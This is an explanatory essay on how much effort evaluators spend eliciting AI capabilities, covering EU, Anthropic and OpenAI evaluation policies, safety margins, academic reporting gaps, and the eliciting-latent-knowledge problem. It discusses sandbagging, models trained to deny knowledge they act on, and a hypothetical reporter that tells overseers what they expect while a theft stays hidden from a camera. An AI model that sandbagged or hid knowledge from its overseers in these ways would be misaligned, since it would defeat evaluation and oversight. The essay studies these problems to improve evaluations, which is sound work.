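The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, a term the Code reserves for work that goes beyond best practice. Signatories must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for instance by fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting inference budgets, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being studied, and give the model the tools and scaffolding it is likely to have in real use.

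The reference actor therefore depends on the scenario, and each developer writes its own scenarios. A developer that imagines a lone amateur can justify a much smaller budget than one that imagines a criminal gang. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, but time is the only part of the effort it quantifies. Evaluators have to design, debug, run and analyse their tests in that period, which is about as long as METR expects a small, experienced team to need for its elicitation procedure. Compute and staffing only have to be "adequate", with enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

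These requirements are all minimums, which is appropriate for assessing misuse. But the Code also covers loss of control, for which a budget can be too large as well as too small, and its elicitation rules set no upper limit. Developers must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are working with its risks when "fully elicited". As Barnett and Thiergart argued, nobody can show that a model is fully elicited, so in practice the phrase has to mean "elicited as far as the budget allowed".

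Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) is less specific. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous, for example through capability evaluations, but doesn't specify an amount. Until October 2024, its testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below dangerous capability levels. Anthropic replaced both numbers with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It said that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to predict the right buffer.

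The 2026 policy describes possible attackers in some detail. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the attacker is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic uses these descriptions to define dangerous levels of capability but doesn't attach an elicitation budget to them.

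In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They adjust their effort to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI may therefore conclude that a hosted model lacks a dangerous capability without having fine-tuned it on the relevant task. That conclusion would be weak evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

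A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Neither document sets an amount of compute, data or attempts. Google DeepMind's framework, as Zhang quotes it, identifies groups with low to medium resources as those who would gain most from help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

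### Vague promises and more specific reports

Twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which was the lowest of the four areas and is the closest to elicitation.

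Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The scores cover companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. They also predate OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

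Anthropic's reason for dropping its numbers is fair, since a rule written for 2023 methods could force evaluators to waste money in 2026. But developers may have another reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Outsiders with access to the accounts could check whether a developer kept a promise to spend 1% of compute, but they would find it very hard to prove that an effort was not "significant".

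A sensible compromise is to leave the amount out of the policy and require it in the report on each test. The Code comes close to this, since developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and what resources their evaluators had. They must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But if a bug or a refusal spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include no spoiled runs 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a verdict depends on a low score.

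Some developers already publish part of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about recent models. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in weapons-related tests, the share of questions the model got right at least once in five attempts. Five attempts are enough to find an ability the model shows half the time, but they have only about a 5% chance of revealing one it shows in 1% of attempts.

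OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b went much further, but readers can't assume that a developer has done the same for a hosted model. Evaluators should therefore state in the verdict whether they fine-tuned the model on the task, even if they didn't.

### How large a safety margin should be

Other people will keep working on a model after its evaluators stop, so the safety margin has to cover the capabilities they might add. Developers choose the size of the margin themselves, but under the Code they must allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

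In 2024, METR tried to measure how much further work could add. It ran agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website or answering science questions with a web browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising. The table shows the main results for GPT-4.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
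| Raw pretrained model | Simple, with worked examples in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| OpenAI's June 2023 release | Simple | 30% (±6) |
| OpenAI's June 2023 release | METR's best: more tools, better prompts, and a second model that picks the best of eight possible actions | 38% (±6) |

METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant, although METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions.

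The right margin therefore depends on what the evaluators tested. A team that tested only the raw model would have needed a margin of at least 26 points, and would have done better to train the model to follow instructions first. For a model with competent post-training, the central estimate of what another team might add is 8 points, so an 8-point margin would be too small about half the time. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points, so a cautious developer would have kept a margin of at least 16.

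These figures may not carry over to a test where scores start at a different level. METR chose tasks of moderate difficulty for its agents, which makes improvements look large. Its work multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4, and the same factor would raise a score of 5% only to 7%. But such an extrapolation can be far too low when a new scaffold supplies the right tools, as when GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71%.

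METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may be too high. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and left out several obvious techniques. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably done less to optimise its models for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for others to improve the models' performance on them.

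In 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with commercial coding tools and again found no significant difference. The agents in its earlier study had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI has since found models that were still improving at 50 million. A margin for a current model therefore has to allow for people who can run more inference than the evaluators did.

Evaluators can estimate that part of the margin from their own results. In AISI's hypothetical case, each doubling of the token limit adds about 5.4 points. If the reference actor could use eight times as many tokens as the evaluators allowed, the three extra doublings would add about 16 points.

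Extra inference can also use up a margin set in training compute, such as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that 25 times as much inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. At that rate, about 12 times as much inference as the evaluator allowed would use up the sixfold buffer. Some customers could easily use that much.

The margin for fine-tuning depends on what the evaluators have already tried. Most of the biology gains on gpt-oss-120b came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so evaluators who have done both can probably justify a smaller margin than those who haven't.

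### When a verdict expires

The record of a failed test stays accurate, but the prediction that nobody like the reference actor will succeed expires. That actor's means improve while the model's weights stay the same. Someone may publish a better scaffold, or release a dataset that an attacker would otherwise have had to pay for. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker's $50,000 buys twice as many, and in AISI's hypothetical case that alone reduces the margin by 5.4 points.

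The table shows which events lead developers to test again or update their published analysis. The last column covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Full assessment before a new model goes on the market; updated report before a deliberate change that undermines the old one does | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Tests for every frontier model, and for updates with unexpectedly large gains |
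| More tools, inference or access | Updated report if the change undermines the old justification | Next regular report | New tests if the old report no longer applies, for example after enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights |
| Better elicitation methods | Updated report if they undermine the old justification | Next regular report | Reassessment "as needed" |
| Passage of time | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Every three to six months | No fixed interval |

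A fixed interval is easy for outsiders to check, but it can be too short as well as too long. In 2024, Anthropic changed its interval for a full round of tests from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to repeat their tests when they could have been improving them. Rules based on events respond faster, but only if somebody notices the event and agrees that it matters. People can easily disagree about whether a new scaffold "materially" improves the state of the art.

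Under the Code, developers must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification. They should state these as measurements where possible. "We will test again if any public scaffold raises the score on our development tasks by more than five points" leaves much less room for argument than a promise to monitor progress. Running a new scaffold on a few dozen development tasks also takes few resources, so a developer can do it every month and save full elicitation for when the score changes.

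Expiry conditions are much less useful for open-weight models, because a new test can't undo the release. The original margin has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use the model.

### What academic papers leave out

Academic researchers who test language models have no equivalent of the Code, and most leave out the details a reader needs to judge whether a result has expired. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in the audit that found about half of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They searched a large research index for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. It could also read the full text of 4,766 of these. The researchers coded a sample themselves to check and correct the model's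 work.

They rated each tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared it with the best model available at the time of the test. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Few papers give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a rating, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The assumption may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to choose a recent model. The typical paper was still behind under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

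The audit found no sign that papers reporting failure had tested especially old models. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best model than papers with positive ones, a difference well within chance. Testing old models is a problem for claims of ability too, but those claims are safer because a newer model can usually do what an older one could.

Papers were even worse at describing elicitation. Each percentage below covers only papers to which the item applied.

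| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Whether the reasoning mode was on, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those published in 2026, so reporting is improving slowly. None of the 705 education papers in that part of the audit reported every setting.

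To illustrate how much the missing details could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor took Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and multiplied it by the effects of nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools. The result was 9.9%. This is a rough sketch rather than a measurement, because they interpolated six of the effects from other comparisons, and the three they took from results on the same benchmark also involved a change of model. But even small losses compound, so nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together preserve only 39%.

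The audit shows that readers usually can't tell whether a paper reached the wrong conclusion. It doesn't show that any particular paper did, because nobody repeated the tests with better models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist and want journals and funders to enforce it. The settings they consider essential are the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompting strategy and sampling settings. With these, a reader could repeat the test. To judge a claim that a model can't do something, the reader would also need to know how hard the researchers tried and whose effort they meant to match.

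### Rewriting "the model cannot do X"

Suppose a developer tests a hosted model called Heron 3.2 and drafts "Heron cannot break into company networks". A version that others could check and use might read as follows.

> From 2 to 27 November 2026, evaluators tested a helpful-only version of Heron 3.2 against simulated networks of medium-sized companies. The reference actor was a criminal group of up to five people with $50,000, three months and no access to the weights. Two engineers spent three weeks improving prompts and three scaffolds on separate development tasks. They did not fine-tune the model on hacking, because customers cannot fine-tune Heron. They then allowed 30 attempts on each of 40 networks and 50 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $12,000. Heron broke into five of the networks (12.5%) at least once, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 26%. The developer considers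 50% dangerous. After its last three releases, better methods raised scores on this test by up to 15 points within six months. Adding 15 points to the top of the interval gives 41%, so the developer judges Heron 3.2 to be below the dangerous level for this group. The verdict expires on 27 May 2027, or earlier if the developer updates the model, offers fine-tuning or loses control of the weights, or if a new method raises the score on the development tasks by more than five points.

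The draft sentence was false, because Heron broke into five of the networks. The longer version gives readers something to disagree with. Someone who worries about a state spy agency can see that the test doesn't cover one. A security expert might object that a patient group would get more than 30 tries at a network before anyone noticed, and ask for the results with 300 tries.

The confidence interval covers only chance differences in which networks were in the test and how the attempts went. It doesn't measure how good the evaluators' methods were, so the developer should also report how those methods did on test models with a planted hacking skill. The verdict covers only misuse. To make a claim about what Heron might do on its own, the evaluators would have to deal with sandbagging, probably by fine-tuning on a limited number of demonstrations.

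A somewhat higher score, still far below 50%, could have changed the verdict. If Heron had broken into ten of the 40 networks, or 25%, the interval would have run from 14% to 40%, and adding 15 points to the top would have given 55%. The developer could then have said only that it couldn't rule out the dangerous level, and if it followed OpenAI's practice, it would have treated Heron as having reached that level. It could also have paid about $48,000 for a larger test on 160 networks. With the same 25% success rate, the top of the interval would have fallen to 32%, and adding 15 points would have given 47%.

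## The same threshold problem in defining what a model knows

A verdict like the one on Heron concerns what a model can do. A model's developer may also want to uncover latent knowledge, which the model has but doesn't report. For example, the model might recommend a plan that it knows would switch off a fire alarm, without saying so. The developer also has to decide when to stop looking for such knowledge.

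### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and machines that people can't operate it themselves. The system's predictor takes the camera's recording and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system learns which forecast videos people approve of, then picks actions that lead to such videos.

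Suppose one series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The forecast video looks perfect, so people approve the actions. But the predictor had to account for the screen to forecast that video correctly. It therefore seems, in some sense, to know that the diamond is gone, but getting it to report this is difficult.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it with correct answers for simple scenarios and hope that it also answers honestly in scenarios they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has computed about the scene, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person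 watching the video would say. If people label every training scenario correctly, both reporters get every training question right. But when a screen hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

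### A problem statement with no threshold

Christiano and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as the model's knowledge, and write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition". They consider the problem solved if the model never gives an answer that it "unambiguously" knows is worse than another, and they leave the final judgment on individual cases to people.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together suggest a model knew better. The question is about a plain fact in the world, and the two answers are far apart. The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands how people use the words in the question. Some feature of the model's computation also tracks the fact reliably and accounts for part of the model's accuracy. In the vault example, if the thief's screen were to tear a week later, the predictor could hardly forecast the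 tear correctly without keeping track of the screen. They don't treat these signs as necessary conditions, and they say that they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model.

Christiano and colleagues do limit the cost of a solution. It should need only a little more computation than training the same model without a reporter, and the finished model should run about as fast. For the $100 million model, a method that needed another $300 million would fail this requirement. They set the limit because developers might not adopt a much more expensive method, and it doesn't affect what the model knows. If only the $300 million method could reveal the theft, Christiano and colleagues could still say that the predictor had known about it all along.

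### Defining knowledge by the cost of extraction

Researchers who want a definition they can apply to any model could instead say that a model knows a fact if some procedure can extract the fact from it using less than a set amount of resources. These resources could include compute, labelled examples, staff time and access to the model's internals.

This limit plays the same role in defining knowledge as an elicitation budget does in defining latent abilities. Raising either one can only add to what the model is said to know or be able to do.

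Some studies already use a limit of this kind. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues. It counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 sampled answers was right. A model that gives the right identifier once in 1,000 attempts would usually fail this test but would probably pass one that allowed 1,000 samples.

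Researchers can also test what a model knows without asking it a question. In a 2021 call for research on measuring the alignment of language models, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, suggested that if researchers can use the probabilities a code-writing model assigns to its tokens to predict which lines contain bugs, they should conclude that the model often "knows" about the bugs.

A definition of what a model knows has to limit how researchers find a procedure as well as what type of procedure they use. *MechELK* (2026) defines a model as having latent knowledge of a fact if some linear function of the activity in one layer scores the correct answer above every alternative. A linear function multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much reasoning itself. But as written, the definition lets researchers choose a new function for each fact. Four possible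 answers give four points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some linear function will almost always rank them in any chosen order. Choosing functions this way would show that the model knows Paris is the capital of France, and also that it knows Lyon is.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training its linear classifier on questions separate from the test questions. The classifier can learn how the model generally represents correct answers, but not the answer to a test question.

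### A limit set too low

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they know it. They trained one on 500 questions about subjects such as health, with answers that always assumed the user was of one gender, and on examples of the model refusing to reveal this. When asked for the user's gender, the version trained to assume the user is female replies that it has no information. But when it has to choose between advice suited to women and advice suited to men, it does about as well as an ordinary model that has been told the user's gender.

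Suppose the limit is ten direct questions. The model denies knowing the user's gender every time, so the researchers conclude that it doesn't know, even though the fact is shaping its advice. A slightly higher limit would probably correct the mistake. Cywiński and colleagues got some of their best results by prefilling the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

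Writing those three words takes almost no compute, but many chat services don't let customers write the start of an answer. A limit stated only in dollars would not account for this obstacle or for the work of thinking of the right question. In the experiment, a second model had to guess the secret from what each method turned up. The researchers had told this second model that the first one knew the user's gender, so it only had to choose between two options. An auditor of an ordinary model might never think to ask whether it knows the user's gender.

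### A limit set too high

If the limit is high enough, researchers can use another language model as the extractor. They copy the original model's internal activity into the extractor, which they may have trained for this purpose, and ask it to describe what the activity contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the descriptions come from the original model's knowledge or the extractor's.

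Suppose the first model reads a sentence about a woman named Alice but has never learned where she comes from. Its internal activity contains her name. The second model read about Alice in its own pretraining, so it recognises the name in that activity and correctly answers that she is from Norway. The researchers then wrongly conclude that the first model knew this.

In controlled tests, Li and colleagues found that when the second model had knowledge that the first one lacked, its answers often reflected its own knowledge. They also found that earlier tests of these methods couldn't have revealed the problem. On six sets of questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, a trained extractor that read Llama's activity averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text of the question. For another model, Ministral, the averages were 61% with the activity and 68% with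 only the text.

Researchers can guard against this error by giving the extractor the same text without the first model's activity. If the extractor answers 70 of 100 questions with the activity and 62 without it, only the extra eight are evidence about the first model. A more knowledgeable extractor would probably raise both numbers, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that it was getting more information from the activity.

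Training can cause the same error without a second model. Researchers who fine-tune a model on 1,000 biographies, including Alice's, have given it the answer. EDL could help show how much the examples added, but the simplest safeguard is to leave the tested facts out of the training data. In the vault example, a sufficiently large reporter might detect a faint reflection in the video that the predictor had ignored. Its warning would be correct, but it would not show that the predictor knew about the theft.

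### Knowledge that a model uses but can't report

A commenter on Barnes's call for research raised a harder case for both definitions. The call repeated the Codex definition, including the condition that a model is capable of X if it can do a larger task that requires X. The commenter doubted that this condition was usable, because someone who sees only a model's outputs can't tell whether the larger task required X itself or something else that includes X. They thought that if suitable prompting and fine-tuning couldn't get a model to do X, the model was probably not capable of it, unless it was being deceptive.

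The reply accepted that the condition needs assumptions about the model's internal workings. But it described a model that uses X in its plans even though no prompt or fine-tuning gets it to output X. The part that works out X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers. People have subconscious knowledge of this kind, which helps them achieve things but can't be put into words, and which they can't train themselves to report.

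The commenter found this mostly plausible but pointed out that doing arithmetic and outputting it are different tasks. A model that must add numbers internally to complete a plan may still be unable to write down the sum.

This distinction limits what an elicitation budget can establish. Suppose X is the location of a blind spot in the vault's camera coverage. The system's plans always pass through the blind spot, but it can't name the location after either $1,000 or $1 million of fine-tuning. At both budgets, evaluators would be right to conclude that it can't state the location but wrong to conclude that it can't exploit it, and no increase in spending on the same training would reveal the error. They would have to test the system on tasks that depend on the blind spot, such as planning a route. Such tests are also needed to assess misuse, because a thief could ask for a route without asking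 where the blind spot is.

If the definition limits effort and counts only the model's answers, the system doesn't know the location, however high the limit. The definition works better if researchers may also examine the model's internals, because at least one part of the system already uses the location to plan. Researchers would still have to translate the location into words, which may take a lot of effort. Christiano and colleagues expect translation to become more complicated as a model's way of thinking moves further from ours. A predictor that reasons about atoms would need a longer translation than one that reasons about solid objects, and they see no obvious upper bound. Under a fixed effort limit, a more advanced model could therefore count as knowing less, even if it used the same facts more effectively.

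Researchers could instead define knowledge by whether the model uses it. They would find the internal feature that represents the blind spot, alter it as if the blind spot had moved two metres to the left, and check whether the planned routes moved too. This definition sets no resource limit, and it resembles the requirement that a feature contribute to the model's accuracy. But researchers still have to find the feature, and a failed search leaves the same doubt as a failed capability test.

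The feature may not exist separately, either. The system might have learned only that a certain route works at three in the morning, which combines the blind spot with the guards' timetable. The 2021 reply treats this as close enough to knowing X if the model would probably realise X after thinking about the subject or learning a little more. It suggests the test is whether the model could use X in a plan to outsmart people who don't know X. "A little more" is itself a small budget of unspecified size. Another reply in the thread concedes that there is no precise definition of fine-tuning minimal enough to reveal what a model already knew.

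### Reports that nobody can check

Evaluators can often check whether a model has done a task. For example, if the blue banana appears on the screen, the model has hacked the computer. The reporter's warning that the diamond is gone may be much harder to confirm, because people need the reporter for cases where they can't work out what happened themselves.

Adding test questions that people can answer doesn't help show whether a reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. Suppose a reporter gets 1,000 such questions right. Either kind of reporter would do so, and if the odds between the two were even before the test, they are still even afterwards.

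Extra training can even make the reporter less honest, whereas an oversized fine-tuning budget in a misuse evaluation mostly wastes money. If people mislabel one scenario in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 will probably contain no mistakes, but a set of a million will contain about 100. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes and the direct translator doesn't, so training would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think researchers could probably find ways to remove or tolerate such errors, and they worry more about the tie that remains when every label is correct.

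The contrast with capability tests is only partial. A laboratory procedure may take months to check, and someone could open the vault and look for the diamond. Researchers can also test extraction methods on facts they already know. Cywiński and colleagues planted facts in their models, and Gekhman and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database. As with password-locked models, though, a method that recovers a planted secret may fail on something no human has worked out.

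Because of this uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case. They reject any method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. Evaluators of abilities rarely need such a strict standard, because a success that anyone can check is good evidence regardless of how the evaluator obtained it.

### Whose effort should set the limit

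Evaluators can base a capability budget on a reference actor, such as a thief with $50,000 and three months. The same method works for defining what a model knows if the worry is that someone will extract private or dangerous information. Gekhman and colleagues mention the risk of a model unexpectedly revealing sensitive information, and a developer can estimate what an intruder would spend to obtain that information.

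In the vault, though, no outsider is trying to find out what the predictor knows. The limit could be what the owner can afford to spend before approving a plan. That would be a reasonable way to decide how thoroughly to investigate, but an odd way to define knowledge. If an owner with $1 million could extract the fact that the diamond is gone and an owner with $10,000 could not, the same predictor would know about the theft in one vault but not in the other.

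The reference actor could also be the model itself, since the danger comes from what its own planning can use. But the planning part of a model may need very little computation to use a fact stored in a form that researchers would need years to decode. It is unclear how to convert that small amount of computation into a limit on the resources researchers can use.

### Facts without the skill to use them

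A model can also have the opposite problem of stating a fact that it can't use. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained language models on biographies and tested what they could do with the facts. Its slides give the example of someone born on October 2, 1996. A model could state the full date but have trouble giving the year alone. It couldn't tell whether the year was even without first writing "1996", and it couldn't say who was born on that date.

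The effort needed to extract a fact therefore depends on the form of the question. The birthday takes almost no effort to extract if researchers start from the name, but they may be unable to extract it if they start from the date. Even when a fact is easy to extract, that is little evidence that the model would apply it at the right moment. Researchers who find that a model knows the temperature a reaction needs haven't shown that it can plan the experiment. They would have to test that ability separately, with its own elicitation budget.

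### A curve or a cutoff

Since none of these considerations determines a particular limit, researchers could report what they extracted at each level of effort without using the word "knows". Vergara-Browne and colleagues did something similar for abilities when they found no principled cutoff. For knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues provide a suitable measure. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and calculate K, the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

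One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It has two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, mostly versions of BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The table shows the results for one model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Scoring method | What researchers need | Pairs in the right order | K |
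|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | Token probabilities | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same probability, adjusted for the answer's length | Token probabilities | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true when asked | Token probabilities and one more prompt per answer | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear classifier | Internal activity and about 2,000 other questions with answers | 8 of 8 | 1 |

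Under K*, the model counts as not knowing who makes the bus if the limit excludes the classifier, and as knowing it perfectly if the limit is higher. A curve would show both results, as well as the partial success of methods that need a smaller budget. It should plot the best result at each budget, because one method can use as much as another and do worse, as the length adjustment did here. It should also show how well the extractor does without the model's internal activity, so readers can subtract the extractor's own contribution.

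A random ranking would put both correct answers on top one time in 15, so this question is weak evidence by itself. But Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions, on four kinds of fact, with each of three small models. In all 12 combinations, the classifier scored higher than the best method using only token probabilities, by a relative average of 40%. The researchers prefer K to K* as their main measure partly because one mislabelled answer can flip K* from 0 to 1. A cutoff on resources would be similarly fragile, since a small change in the resources a method needs could switch a fact from unknown to known.

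Even a full curve requires a decision about what counts as extraction. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples. The researchers could discover this only because they already had the correct answer and added it to the answers being ranked. The model's default answers were 21.2% accurate. Choosing the classifier's top-ranked answer from the model's own samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Most of the total improvement would be unavailable to someone who didn't know the answers, so researchers should draw separate curves for recognising a fact and producing it.

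The main objection to reporting only a curve is that somebody has to act on it. A chart of K against cost doesn't determine whether the owner of the vault should approve or reject a plan, so the owner has to choose a point on the chart, perhaps without understanding it as well as the researchers do.

A worst-case guarantee also needs a threshold, because "the reporter reveals everything the predictor knows" has no definite meaning until someone decides which facts count as known. Researchers could instead offer a series of guarantees, such as that the reporter reveals every fact they could extract for under $1,000, under $10,000 and so on. But the facts most likely to defeat a guarantee are those just beyond its limit. Christiano and colleagues can postpone choosing a threshold because they are mainly refuting proposed methods, which takes only one clear failure far from any borderline. To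 certify a method, they would also have to cover the borderline cases. They accept this, and think that reaching the point where people argue over whether a model "really knew" would already be significant progress.

Sometimes the decision at hand can set the threshold. Suppose the diamond is worth $1 million and the owner thinks there is a 2% chance that a plan hides a theft. A $5,000 procedure that reveals half of such thefts would save $10,000 on average, so the owner should pay for it. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden theft falls to about 1%. A further $50,000 procedure that reveals half of the remaining thefts would save only about $5,000 on average, so the owner should stop. If the diamond were worth $100 million, the second procedure would save about $500,000 and the owner should pay for it, even though the predictor would be identical.
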